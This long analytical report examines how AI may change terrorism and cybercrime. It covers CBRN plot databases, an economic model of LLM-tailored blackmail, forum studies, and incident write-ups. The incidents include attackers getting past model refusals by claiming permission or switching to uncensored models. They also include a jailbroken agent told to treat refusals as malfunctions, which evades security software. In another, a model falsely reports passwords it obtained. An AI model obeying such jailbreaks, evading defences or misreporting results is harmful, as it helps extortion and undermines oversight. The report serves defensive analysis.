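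Some plotters do switch between CBRN and conventional attacks, much as some hijackers may have turned to kidnapping after airports introduced screening. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes a database of CBRN plots and attacks by ideologically motivated groups and individuals. It includes 32 abandoned plots, at least 12 of which led to a conventional plot. In 2016 a British couple planned to use poison and then turned to a bomb. In 2017 an Islamic State cell in Sydney dropped a chemical plot, failed to get a bomb onto an aircraft, and then returned to planning a chemical attack, which the authorities prevented.

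Binder notes in passing that a government might therefore prefer not to steer plotters away from CBRN weapons if it expected them to fail or expose themselves. The danger is that plotters keep learning. Aum's failures did not discourage it, and going unpunished for its early attacks made it bolder. When police arrested three of its leaders over a land fraud in 1990, the cult dismantled its weapons facilities for fear of a raid, but it resumed the work in 1992. As its biological weapons failed, it turned to chemical weapons, which killed people.

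### Why most groups keep to guns and bombs

Very few groups have followed Aum or al-Qaeda in seeking mass-casualty weapons. Modern terrorists rely almost entirely on guns and bombs, and *Choose Your Weapon* (Koehler-Derrick and Milton, 2017) uses data on more than 350 groups to study how they choose between the two. It argues that the choice depends mainly on a group's goals and size. A gunman runs a high risk of death or capture, so a group with few recruits tends to avoid firearms. A group that wants to keep order in a territory needs firearms because they are more precise than bombs.

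The data supported both parts of the argument, except for militias and groups whose goals extend beyond national borders. Al-Qaeda has such goals, so the theory is least reliable for the kind of group that has shown the most interest in CBRN weapons. *Rifling Through the Terrorists' Arsenal* (Jackson and Frelinger, 2007) examined a random sample of terrorist incidents and also found that groups differ considerably in how they use technology. Even if groups generally prefer simple weapons, a few may like to experiment.

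Reliability is the most obvious reason for the preference. A group that plans one attack a year needs it to succeed, and a failed attack may expose its members to the police without achieving anything. Bergen lists recent attacks in the United States that needed almost no preparation, such as the truck attack that killed 14 people in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025. By contrast, the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a biological weapons researcher with access to a secure government laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

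Groups also tend to keep using the methods they know, because a group that already has bomb-makers and arms suppliers can improve what it does much more easily than it can start a laboratory. Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher whose work Bergen describes, interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram. They had used AI for the kind of violence the group already practised, planning attacks and designing explosives, but not for CBRN weapons.

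Supporters also matter to groups that want recruits, donations or political concessions. Some of the doubts that Wesley found among al-Qaeda's leaders were about how their own side would react. Aum had less reason to worry about public opinion, because it expected almost everyone outside the cult to die.

Money and territory do not remove these obstacles. At its height, the Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's, yet its chemical weapons were crude. So were those of its predecessor, al-Qaeda in Iraq. According to the CIA officer who ran operations against that group's bomb network, its chemical bombs killed people through the explosion, not the chemical.

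### What the records show

Until recently, most writing about CBRN terrorism relied on theory or a handful of famous cases. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced a database of 517 events between 1990 and 2017, ranging from early plots to completed attacks. According to *Breaking taboos*, a study of why insurgents use these weapons, 224 of the 517 involved actual use. The version Binder described in January 2025 covers 593 events up to 2024, including 284 attacks or attempted attacks, or about eight a year worldwide. By comparison, the US State Department counted hundreds of transnational terrorist attacks of all kinds every year in the early 1970s.

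Most of the 284 were far from mass-casualty attacks. Only 65 are known to have killed anyone through the chemical, biological or radiological material itself. The known death toll over 35 years is 546, though Binder thinks the true figure is probably higher because reports on some attacks give no numbers.

Ambitious plans were also less likely to reach an attack. Chemical weapons featured in 77% of all events and 83.5% of attacks, while biological weapons featured in 22% of events but only 10% of attacks. This implies that about half the chemical plots reached an attempt, compared with about a fifth of the biological ones. Some biological plots may have failed because police found them early, so the difference doesn't measure technical difficulty alone.

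A few organisations account for much of the total. Binder identifies three main surges in attacks, by Aum in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and the Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. At least 43% of attacks took place in or near an active insurgency. The number of events has generally fallen since about 2000, and no year after 2017 has had more than ten. Over the same period the internet made technical information far easier to find, which suggests that most groups lacked more than information.

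The database relies on public sources, so it would usually miss a group that briefly considered a CBRN attack before choosing a bomb. Binder suspects there may be many such cases. If so, the figures undercount both the groups that wanted these weapons and those that changed their minds.

In a companion database of individual attackers, twelve people acting alone carried out attacks that killed five or more people, 203 in total. All twelve had criminal motives, and only one was known to have an advanced education. Killing several people with a poisonous substance has evidently not required great expertise. Terrorists could have done it more often than they did, so their preference for guns and bombs must be partly a choice.

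### Exaggerated fear and a worse future

Past predictions give reason for caution. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after Aum's attacks, several senior public figures and political scientists expected terrorists to cause a "mass casualty event" with a CBRN weapon within five or ten years. Bergen recounts how such fears influenced American policy after 2001. Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a full biohazard suit, and the belief that Iraq might pass weapons to al-Qaeda helped lead to war. Over the next two decades, terrorists produced only crude weapons.

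Bergen nevertheless thinks the future may be worse, because AI and synthetic biology could lower the high barriers that made terrorists fail in the past. Many militants are educated enough to take advantage of this. More than half of those behind five major jihadist attacks had attended university, and engineering was their most common subject. Bergen also notes that Stanford scientists designed and made 16 new viruses, none of them pathogens, with an AI program, though he acknowledges that such work is still highly complex and needs special laboratories.

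He takes the new warnings more seriously than the old ones because they come from leaders of the AI industry, who know far more about their models than the Bush administration knew about Iraq's weapons. But these leaders have interests too, since warning that their product is dangerous also advertises how powerful it is. Evidence of what the models can do is a stronger reason for worry than the warnings themselves.

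Harmouch is more worried about al-Qaeda itself. Books and statements by its senior figures since 2022 call for CBRN weapons, and one urged followers to place talented young people in leading universities. The group has regained safe havens in Afghanistan and parts of Africa, while American intelligence agencies can see less of what happens there. Harmouch argues that cheap laboratory equipment, drones and AI have turned the technical barrier from a "hard ceiling" into a "permeable threshold". She concedes that there is little direct evidence of current biological or chemical weapons work, and that nobody knows how much al-Qaeda is using the new technology.

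Bergen and Harmouch both expect the barriers to fall, but they explain the past differently. Bergen thinks the weapons were too hard to make. Harmouch credits the pressure the United States and its allies put on al-Qaeda after 2001, and writes that the group did not lack ambition or even technical capability.

Aum's history favours Bergen's explanation. Japanese law gave religious organisations some protection from state interference, and the cult had years to work, a lot of money and several trained scientists, but its biological weapons still failed. Al-Qaeda also had a sanctuary in Afghanistan before the invasion, and more than two years of work there produced no weapon. Harmouch herself attributes Aum's failure to a lack of capability and says that al-Qaeda's anthrax project faced the same limitation. Counterterrorism operations surely stopped later plots, but they can't explain failures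 that preceded them.

If difficulty was the main obstacle, a tool that supplies the missing skill could matter more than another safe haven. It would matter most to the few groups that already want mass casualties. A group that prefers guns because they are dependable, or because its supporters would object to anything worse, has less reason to switch.

Specialists also disagree about what officials should say in public. Harmouch wants them to warn openly about CBRN terrorism to build public support for prevention. Binder and Ackerman (2023), in *CBRN Terrorism*, agree that the threat will persist and might grow, but caution authorities not to exaggerate or amplify it. Zawahiri's message supports their caution. His enemies' repeated claim that the weapons were easy to make caught his attention, and officials can warn about the threat without making that claim.

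## How AI could make tailored attacks on ordinary people pay

Criminals who want money far outnumber groups that want mass-casualty weapons, and AI could change whom those criminals find worth attacking. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument that it will. LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and an exploit is a working way to take advantage of a software flaw.

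Carlini and colleagues start from an attacker's choice between depth and breadth. An attacker can put a lot of effort into one rich target, such as a bank, or build one crude attack that works on millions of people. Ransomware that encrypts every file on a computer is a broad attack, because nearly everyone wants their files back and the criminal needs to know nothing about the victim. A particular victim might pay far more to keep one of those files secret, but somebody would have to read the files to find it, and no gang can afford to have people read the files of a million victims.

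A model can read victims' data in place of a human attacker. If it does so cheaply enough, attackers no longer have to choose between tailoring their attacks and targeting many people, and ordinary people lose the protection of not being worth an attacker's time.

### The equation and two predictions

The argument rests on what Carlini and colleagues call a toy model:

value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and building the attack

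This rearranges the earlier rule for choosing between attacks to show that part of the cost is fixed. An attacker has to find a flaw only once, however many people use the software. A program with 10,000 users is usually easier to break into than one with 10 million, because fewer experts have tested it, but not a thousand times easier.

Suppose a criminal makes $1 from each victim, and a flaw costs $500,000 to find and use in a popular program but $5,000 in an obscure one. These figures are invented.

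Popular program: $1 × 1,000,000 − $500,000 = $500,000

Obscure program: $1 × 1,000 − $5,000 = −$4,000

If a model cuts both costs by 90%, the popular program is worth $950,000 and the obscure one $500. The obscure program is now worth attacking, and thousands like it have never been checked for flaws. The first prediction is therefore that attacks will spread to little-used software.

The second prediction is that criminals will make more money from each victim. A model that reads a victim's messages and photographs could find whatever that person would pay most to protect. This could work even on people who have backups and would ignore an ordinary ransom demand. Carlini and colleagues expect criminals to move from locking files to blackmail tailored to each victim. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) also forecasts that AI agents will make it cheaper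 to customise each attack.

Models' mistakes hinder criminals less than they hinder most users. If 10% of attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value.

Both predictions are about criminals who already run phishing or ransomware operations and who would keep seeking money, but from different targets. Carlini and colleagues added that higher profits might also draw in new criminals. They doubted that the models of early 2025 would much help states, which can already pay for experts.

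### What the models could find in 2025

The researchers tested whether a model could find valuable secrets in half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. The emails have been public for years.

The researchers first looked for passwords. An older tool, which companies use to stop confidential data from leaking, found slightly more than 300, and just under 70% of what it flagged was correct. A language model found over 600, with more than 95% correct. Running the older tool on the whole collection cost $1.50, while the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100. The researchers estimated that the model was more profitable if a password was worth more than 40 cents to the criminal, or a credit card number more than $4.48. These thresholds assume that weeding out false results costs nothing. They are also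 based on old emails, and people now email passwords much less often.

The next experiment came closer to blackmail. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the more capable models, each employee's emails in turn and asked it to describe the people that employee wrote to. It correctly identified a man who was having an affair with a colleague. The affair wasn't stated in any single message, so the model had to infer it from the tone and subjects of many emails to two different women. No other model they tried did this reliably, and processing the whole collection this way would have cost several thousand dollars.

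Other searches covered recordings, scans and photographs.

| Material | What the model found | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| 680 Enron recordings, about 23 hours | Three conversations that clearly incriminated the company | Up to $15 |
| 83,741 scanned pages about the Kennedy assassination | 708 genuine social security numbers, against 142 for older tools | Not stated |
| 540 phone photos taken by one of the researchers | Relatives' birth dates, addresses and jobs, and a medical detail | Not stated |
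| A million random images from the web | 12 documents with real financial information | About $10,000 |

The last search would have cost more than $800 per document, far too much to be worthwhile. But random web images are not representative of what people keep on their phones, and the 540 photos revealed much more.

Writing in a language other than English had also protected some people. When the researchers translated a sample of the emails, the older tool found 21 passwords in Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin, less than a tenth of what it found in English. The model's results varied by no more than 6% between languages.

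Further tests assumed that an attacker already controlled the accounts and machines the models acted on. One model read private messages and photos on a test Facebook account and sent a message from it. Another filled in a $500 transfer on a large bank's website, at a cost of $3, although the bank's second confirmation step would have stopped a real theft. A third altered five different kinds of web server to record users' passwords, but failed to restart one of them. A competent programmer could do any of this by hand, but not on thousands of machines with different setups.

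To test the prediction about obscure software, the researchers had a model examine 200 browser extensions (small programs that add features to a web browser), each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model reported flaws in 54, and the researchers confirmed 19 by hand, three of them serious. The model could not yet build working attacks itself.

The search cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw. Companies with millions of users paid an average reward of $501 for reports of similar flaws. If the price were proportional to the number of users, a flaw in a program with 1,000 users would be worth about 50 cents. Carlini and colleagues accepted that this attack was unprofitable and thought all the others probably were too. They expected that to change as models became cheaper.

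### Prices and abilities since then

They supported this expectation by citing the research group Epoch AI for a 9-fold to 900-fold fall in the price of a given level of performance over three years. Epoch AI had found a fall of that size per year, so they understated their best evidence. Epoch AI also cautioned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

Costs have fallen more slowly by other measures. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.23-fold on another. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that the price of using the cheapest class of models halves about every 1.1 years. This decline is slower partly because the models in that class also become more capable each year.

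Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast. The newest models can be expensive to run because they produce much longer outputs, but a blackmailer doesn't need them, since a 2025 model could already spot an affair. If searching the 150 Enron mailboxes cost $3,000, the cost per person was $20. By December 2026, 19 months after the Enron paper appeared, the same search would cost about $3 per person if prices fell 3.23-fold a year, and about 60 cents if they fell ninefold.

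Models have also become much better at attacking software. In April 2026 Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not release to the public. According to Anthropic, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Mythos Preview turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times, while an earlier model had done so only twice in several hundred attempts.

Criminals can't freely use every such model, and AI companies can monitor the ones they run for misuse. Carlini and colleagues warned that this monitoring fails once open-weight models are good enough. In *Failure got cheap*, the blogger lucavauda reports that by August 2026 GLM-5.3, a new model from a developer of open-weight models, had slightly overtaken the leading closed models on a test of finding flaws but was still about 20 points behind on a test of exploiting them.

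### Small targets and large ones

Xiao, Killian and colleagues came close to testing the first prediction directly. Smart contracts are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency automatically. In October 2025 they ran OpenAI's GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, using a simulated copy of the blockchain so that no real money was at risk. It found two new flaws, which would have let a thief take $3,694. Running the model cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, leaving a profit of $218 before wages.

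Five months after Carlini and colleagues judged such attacks too expensive, searching minor programs was roughly breaking even. However, the test favoured the attacker in one respect, because a thief can take money directly from a flawed smart contract without negotiating a ransom. The researchers also left out contracts with less than $1,000 available to trade.

Most of the money is still in a few large targets. When Xiao and colleagues tested models on smart contracts that thieves had robbed in 2025, two flaws accounted for 92% of the value the models could have stolen. The amount they could steal depended mainly on how much the contract held, and little on how complicated the flaw was.

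One weakness in the first prediction is that the same models also make popular software cheaper to attack. lucavauda notes that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in about 1,000 attempts costing less than $20,000 in total. One broker offers up to $7 million for a complete attack on an iPhone. On this view, cheaper attempts mainly lead attackers to make many more of them, on targets of every size.

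The same is true in the invented example, where a 90% fall in cost added $450,000 to the value of attacking the popular program and only $4,500 to the value of attacking the obscure one. A criminal would start attacking obscure programs without giving up popular ones. That still counts as a change of choice, because it widens the mix of targets.

If defenders make popular programs much safer but not obscure ones, attackers may move to the obscure ones because they are easier to attack. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that models help defenders find and fix flaws, and that the price of a dependable attack won't fall to the price of running a model. Defenders then mainly lack people to check reports and release the fixes. Large software companies have such people, but of the extension developers whom Carlini and colleagues contacted, only one replied and fixed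 the flaw.

### Would ordinary people pay?

Blackmail is profitable only if it brings in more than it costs to read the victims' data. The evidence on how often victims pay comes from organisations, and most don't. When criminals stole data without encrypting anything, 19% of victims paid in the third quarter of 2025, according to Coveware figures in Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows*. By the second quarter of 2026, the rate was 15%.

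Private individuals may respond to blackmail differently from companies. A company usually has to tell regulators about a theft whether or not it pays, so it can't buy complete silence, whereas someone hiding an affair has no regulator to notify. Coveware also observes that companies quickly learn how little paying gets them, while first-time victims are strongly inclined to avoid a loss. Nearly every private victim would be a first-time victim. But individuals have much less money than companies, and no better way to check that the blackmailer has deleted anything.

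If 15% of the people threatened would pay $300, about what ransomware attackers demanded when most of their victims were individuals, a criminal would make roughly $45 per person threatened. The expected income per mailbox depends on how many people have a secret worth paying to protect.

| Share of people with a usable secret | Expected takings per mailbox searched |
|---|---|
| 1 in 150 | $0.30 |
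| 1 in 10 | $4.50 |
| 1 in 2 | $22.50 |

If the share is 1 in 150, the search loses money even at 60 cents. At 1 in 10, it lost money in 2025 but would make a profit now at either price estimate. At 1 in 2, it was already slightly profitable in 2025. These figures leave out the cost of breaking in and the risk of prison.

The share of people with a usable secret therefore matters more than the exact price of the model, and nobody has measured it. The Enron search found one affair among 150 people, but it covered work emails and the model was only describing relationships. Carlini (2025), in *Are large language models worth it?*, expects almost everyone to have a usable secret. It might be an affair, a lie on a CV or cheating in an exam, but many people with such a secret would rather risk exposure than pay.

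### Negotiating and collecting

A criminal who spends more than $45 worth of time on each person threatened will lose money, even if the reading is free. By the same arithmetic, an organisation is worth about $22,500, or 500 times as much, based on a 15% chance of the $150,000 median payment that Coveware reported for the second quarter of 2026. As long as people conduct the negotiations, a gang has a strong financial reason to spend its time on companies.

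The Silent Ransom Group already tailors its attacks on law firms by hand. Coveware emphasises that the groups now pursuing senior partners do not use sophisticated technical methods. Tailoring by hand is the old approach of putting a lot of effort into a few victims, and it pays because those victims are rich. To blackmail ordinary people, attackers would need a model to do the persuading as well as the reading.

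The experts consulted for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) were sceptical that AI would increase ransoms much. There was a strong consensus that the payment depends more on the victim's finances, backups and insurance than on the attacker's skill. Some also argued that technical ability does not carry over to negotiation, which takes psychology. But they were considering companies with revenues of $10 million to $50 million and gangs that already set their prices professionally. Such gangs have little to gain from an AI negotiator, whereas a gang that wants to threaten 10,000 private people needs one. The experts' main argument for larger ransoms was that AI could pick out the most damaging data and estimate what a victim can afford, which is close to what Carlini and colleagues predict.

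Mistakes are also expensive when people carry out the attacks. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) showed that attackers suffer from false positives, people they pursue who yield nothing. As good victims become rarer, the share of those victims that an attacker can profitably pursue falls steeply. In the search of a million web images, the model flagged 210 as financially sensitive, but only 12 were. A gang that had to follow up such results by hand would waste most of its time, but sending an automated threat to the wrong person costs almost nothing.

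Collecting the money looks like a smaller obstacle. Early ransomware gangs collected a few hundred dollars at a time from individuals, many of whom had presumably never bought bitcoin.

### What would settle it

If attacks are spreading to little-used software, the share of attacks that exploit it should rise. A rise in the number of these attacks would not be enough evidence, because cheaper attempts should increase attacks on all software. A rise in reported flaws would not be enough either, because honest researchers now have the same tools and will find more flaws in obscure programs whether or not criminals look there. It would weaken the prediction if criminals were clearly using AI to find new flaws but still exploited them almost entirely in popular products.

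The clearest sign of the second shift would be many private people receiving demands that mention real secrets from their own files, with the price adjusted to what each could pay. Carlini wrote in November 2025 that recent malware had begun to do this, though a few cases would show only that it is possible. It would count against the prediction if gangs with cheap, capable models and control of thousands of personal devices still sent everyone the same demand.

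Sophos found a recent rise in encryption, which is some evidence against a shift towards blackmailing private individuals, but its survey covers only organisations. Private victims have a strong reason to tell nobody, so such a shift could go on for some time before it appeared in any figures.

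## What criminals have done with AI so far

Victims of blackmail often tell nobody, but criminals talk to each other on underground forums, where they advertise services, ask for help and complain about tools that don't work. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre has collected more than 100 million of these posts and chat messages, going back more than 15 years.

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, first released in March 2026, Hughes, Collier and Thomas searched this collection for signs of how forum members had used AI since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They concluded that AI had mainly helped criminals do more of the fraud and automation they were already doing.

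### How a criminal innovation spreads

Hughes and colleagues borrow a model from earlier research by Anderson and others to understand which criminal uses of AI might catch on. The model treats criminals who adopt a new technology as entrepreneurs, and has six stages that a new kind of crime must get through.

| Stage | What it involves | What it might mean for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | Something makes the crime possible | Capable models that anyone can use |
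| Barriers to entry | Newcomers need certain skills or resources | Knowing enough to correct a model's mistakes |
| Routes to scale | Experimenters compete to turn a trick into a business | Selling a finished AI tool to other criminals |
| Bottlenecks | One step can't keep up with the rest | Collecting money and dealing with customers |
| Defenders | Nobody stops the crime effectively | AI companies and banks that fail to notice it |
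| Saturation | Competition limits further growth | Too many gangs pursuing the same victims |

Removing one obstacle lets a crime grow only until another one limits it. If a gang uses AI to send a hundred times as many scam messages but still has only two people answering replies, its income will stop growing once those two are fully occupied.

Criminals also lack much of what helps ordinary start-ups, such as outside investors, protection from predatory rivals and reliable news about what works. Hughes and colleagues argue that many experiments therefore fail before they grow, and that disruptive innovations are extremely rare. Criminals usually adapt technology that companies, universities and governments have already developed, and seldom invent their own.

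### Two scenarios and what the forums showed

Hughes and colleagues describe two scenarios, one for the most and one for the least they think AI could disrupt cybercrime. They call the first the Stand-Alone Complex, a phrase from the Japanese animated series *Ghost in the Shell*. In it, criminals can buy a "gang in a box" made up of AI agents, models that use software tools and carry out long series of steps by themselves. One person could then run an operation that used to need an organisation.

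The lower scenario is "vibercrime", named after vibe coding, which means writing software by describing it to a chatbot in plain language. In it, skilled criminals become somewhat more productive and some unskilled people join in with badly made tools, but the business of cybercrime stays much the same. Both scenarios could involve entry, meaning new people becoming attackers, but neither depends on attackers having new goals.

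To find out which scenario was closer to reality, the researchers searched for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding". After dropping discussions that began before November 2022, they had 97,895 threads, the last from 10 December 2025. Software sorted these into 122 topics, and the researchers picked out 11 about AI. None of the 11 had more than 100 new threads in a month. Two researchers then analysed 3,203 threads closely, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

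AI made the most difference where criminals were already automating their work. They used it to fill websites with text that would rank highly in search engines, to run fake social media accounts and to write messages for romance scams. Skilled programmers used it as they might in an ordinary job, to check for errors or look up a piece of code. Less skilled people gained little from it, because they could already download ready-made attack scripts that worked better than anything they could get a chatbot to write.

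Chatbots sold specifically for crime made little difference either. Sellers advertised WormGPT and similar products as having no safety restrictions, and many forum members asked for free access, but hardly anyone described doing anything useful with them. Hughes and colleagues also doubt that a chatbot can replace the forums as a way into crime, because newcomers value the social contact and sense of belonging as much as the instruction.

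Up to the end of 2025, AI had mostly made these criminals more efficient, without noticeably lowering the skill needed to join them.

The study covers the ordinary cybercrime underground and leaves out states and serious organised crime. It may also miss very profitable uses of AI, because anyone who found one would have a good reason not to post about it. Models also improved a great deal in 2026. The extended dataset runs to 10 July 2026 and contains 175,290 threads. Mentions of Claude rose rapidly early that year, but they don't show that anyone used it to commit a crime.

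One of their experiments shows how other evidence on this subject could make AI-assisted hacking seem typical when it isn't. They had an AI model pick out threads about vibe coding and hacking, and it chose 2,603, or less than 3% of the total. About four in five of these were relevant, but reading only them would have given a misleading picture, because the selection left out other uses of AI that were far more common.

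### What attackers typed

*Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) examines criminals' conversations with AI models. Researchers at Talos, Cisco's security research arm, collected logs that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor had left on attackers' computers. The attackers used AI mainly to write malicious software, run criminal campaigns on a larger scale and search for flaws in other people's software.

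Talos agrees with the Cambridge researchers that skill matters. Novices could produce malicious programs that worked but did little, and they couldn't improve them. Experts got far more out of the same models.

The two studies had different findings on whether safety restrictions hinder criminals. Hughes and colleagues found encouraging signs that the restrictions were holding criminals back. Talos found that most attackers got past them, usually by just telling the model that they had permission. When a model refused one attacker's request, the attacker switched to an uncensored model, which complied.

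The difference may come from whom each team could observe. Talos's logs come only from people who were using AI on their own machines, so they leave out anyone who gave up early or never started, while forums include those people. Restrictions could therefore deter many casual users but still do little to stop a determined one.

### The campaigns Anthropic disclosed in 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal also used Claude to help choose which data to steal and to analyse the victims' finances to set the demands, some of which exceeded $500,000.

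This resembles the tailored blackmail that Carlini and colleagues had predicted earlier that year, except that the victims were organisations, not private individuals. The criminal wanted money, and stealing data without encrypting it was already an established method. Notably, one person with an AI model did work that would normally take a team.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets, which were of the kind spies have long tried to break into.

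Hughes and colleagues regard this campaign as using automation to scale up widely available tools, not as innovation. They also cite a rebuttal that suggests the AI often failed. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. Neither campaign shows that AI gave an attacker a new objective, and both involved familiar kinds of targets.

### JADEPUFFER

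In July 2026 Sysdig, which sells products for detecting attacks on cloud computers, announced what it considered the first ransomware attack carried out from start to finish by an AI model. Sysdig called the attacker JADEPUFFER. According to *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), the attacker broke into a server that ran software for building AI applications, then moved on to its real target, a company's database server.

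Clark, Sysdig's director of threat research, gives several reasons to think an AI agent was in control. The attack code was full of comments explaining the purpose of each step, which people rarely write in code they will use once. After a failed login, the agent worked out the cause and fixed it in 31 seconds. It also understood and acted on ordinary text it found during the attack. Sysdig recorded more than 600 separate pieces of attack code in a short time.

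In an August 2026 article for RUSI, Lyne and MacColl dispute the claim that the attack was automated from end to end. They write that a human still chose the targets, built the infrastructure and oversaw the attack at every stage.

The two accounts are partly about different things. Sysdig could see the commands that arrived at the server, but not the instructions somebody had given the agent, so its evidence is mostly about who carried out the attack, not who picked the victim. The agent logged into the database server with an administrator's password that Sysdig never saw it steal, which suggests that it had help. Clark does not know where the password came from. A person may have supplied it, though the agent could also have found it in an earlier attack.

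However, Lyne and MacColl link to Sysdig's account, which does not describe anyone overseeing the attack at every stage. Lyne, as a senior police officer, may know things that are not in the article. Sysdig sells protection against such threats, so it has a commercial reason to announce a new kind. But it published the timings behind its conclusion and listed what it could not establish. Most likely, a person chose the victim and an agent did most of the rest. If so, the attack is evidence of greater efficiency, not of an AI model choosing new targets.

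The extortion was badly done. The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records and deleted entire databases, but it never saved the key, so the victim could not have recovered the records by paying. Popp's AIDS Trojan had failed in 1989 for the opposite reason, because the program contained the key.

The Bitcoin address given for payment is one that programming guides commonly use as an example, so the model could have reproduced it from its training data. The address also belongs to a real wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin over the years. Sysdig can't tell whether the attacker owns that wallet, so any ransom a victim paid could have gone to a stranger.

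Clark nevertheless concludes that running ransomware no longer takes much skill. He expects agents to make it almost free to try every old, publicly known flaw on every neglected server. This differs from the prediction that attackers will find new flaws in little-used software, but in both cases organisations that had not been worth the effort of attacking would become targets.

### Ransomware for AI models

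*JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the attacker returned to the same server later that month, this time with ransomware built to encrypt about 180 types of file, many of them used to store AI models and their training data. When its first attempt to install the ransomware failed, the agent tried six different scripts in under five and a half minutes until one worked.

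AI models are promising targets for ransom because ordinary backups protect them less well. A company may have spent weeks training a model since it last saved a copy, and Sysdig estimates that repeating the lost work would cost between $75,000 and $500,000 per model. The attackers had also corrected their earlier mistake with the key. Their new program used a type of encryption that lets an attacker keep the key needed to unlock the files.

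This incident comes closest to a new target of all those described here because the attacker threatened something different, though the victim was the same. Sysdig found no sign that the program could steal data and no website for publishing it, so the attacker was relying entirely on how much the files would cost to replace. The program contained an address for negotiating, which suggests the objective was still money.

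Criminals gained this new target because companies began to keep valuable AI models on their servers, not because AI made the criminals more capable. Hughes and colleagues cite a widespread expectation that AI will first affect cybercrime by changing what there is to attack, as ordinary businesses adopt it. An analyst who considers only how AI helps attackers would miss these new targets.

### An attack on schools

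In September 2026, a partner of the ransomware group 3AM attacked a group of UK schools that shared computer systems. *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* (Coker, 2026) reports that the attacker stole financial data. *37 Machines Encrypted in UK School AI-assisted Ransomware Attack* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the attacker got into three networks.

The evidence that the attacker used AI comes from Bitdefender, the security company that investigated the attack. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes a mixture of human and machine behaviour. When a command failed, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, whether the attacker had changed one word or rewritten the whole command. A person would normally need longer for a complete rewrite. The attacker took several minutes to move on to a new task, possibly because a person was reading the results and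 deciding what to do next.

Some commands also contained errors typical of an AI model working from memory. But Bitdefender never had access to the attacker's own computer, so it can't say which model the attacker used or whether a person was copying commands back and forth between a chatbot and the schools' network.

Ransomware groups had attacked schools for years, so neither the target nor the objective was new. Baciu emphasises that the methods were familiar too. The AI seems to have helped most with the fiddly work of linking the schools' separate networks so that the attacker could move between them. That may have let the attacker reach more schools than would otherwise have been worth the effort, but Baciu offers this account of the AI's role as an interpretation rather than a finding.

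### The telecom intrusion

A case that became public in November 2026 shows much more clearly how a person and an AI agent divided the work. The agent spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecommunications company and 13 organisations that used its data centre and cloud services. *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) reports the findings of Malbear Labs, a research group that discovered the attacker's working files, including more than 70 transcripts of the agent's sessions, on an unprotected server.

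The agent ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The attacker had given it about 78,000 characters of instructions, including one to treat any refusal as a malfunction. Malbear found no refusals in the transcripts.

The person in charge wrote very little. They chose which part of the company's network to attack, told the agent to leave three machines alone, and asked about some of the weaknesses it had found. Otherwise they mostly wrote messages such as "Go on" and "Stop". When security software blocked the agent, it changed its approach without asking. In one case it wrote a replacement for a tool it could no longer use.

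The agent logged that it had reached customers' billing records and a database of millions of patient records. Malbear's account does not indicate whether anyone checked this with the victims, and Claude made false claims about passwords in 2025, which is a reason for caution. It is also unclear how many of the 13 organisations the agent got into.

Malbear thinks the attacker was probably of Chinese origin but did not link the attack to a government. The objective is uncertain because there was no ransom demand or known buyer for the data. The main target was not new, since telecom companies have long attracted both spies and thieves. But an attacker working by hand might have ignored most of the 13 organisations in the company's data centre, while an agent could try them all with little extra effort. The attacker gave the agent part of a network to attack, though, and may not have cared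 who was on it.

The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) describes a similar case from December. Microsoft linked an AI attack tool to a break-in at an internet provider, where the attacker looked at subscriber records and took control of three servers within 13 minutes.

### One person with many targets

Other recent cases involve a single person attacking many organisations at once. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes an operator who used 12 AI agents to attack organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services.

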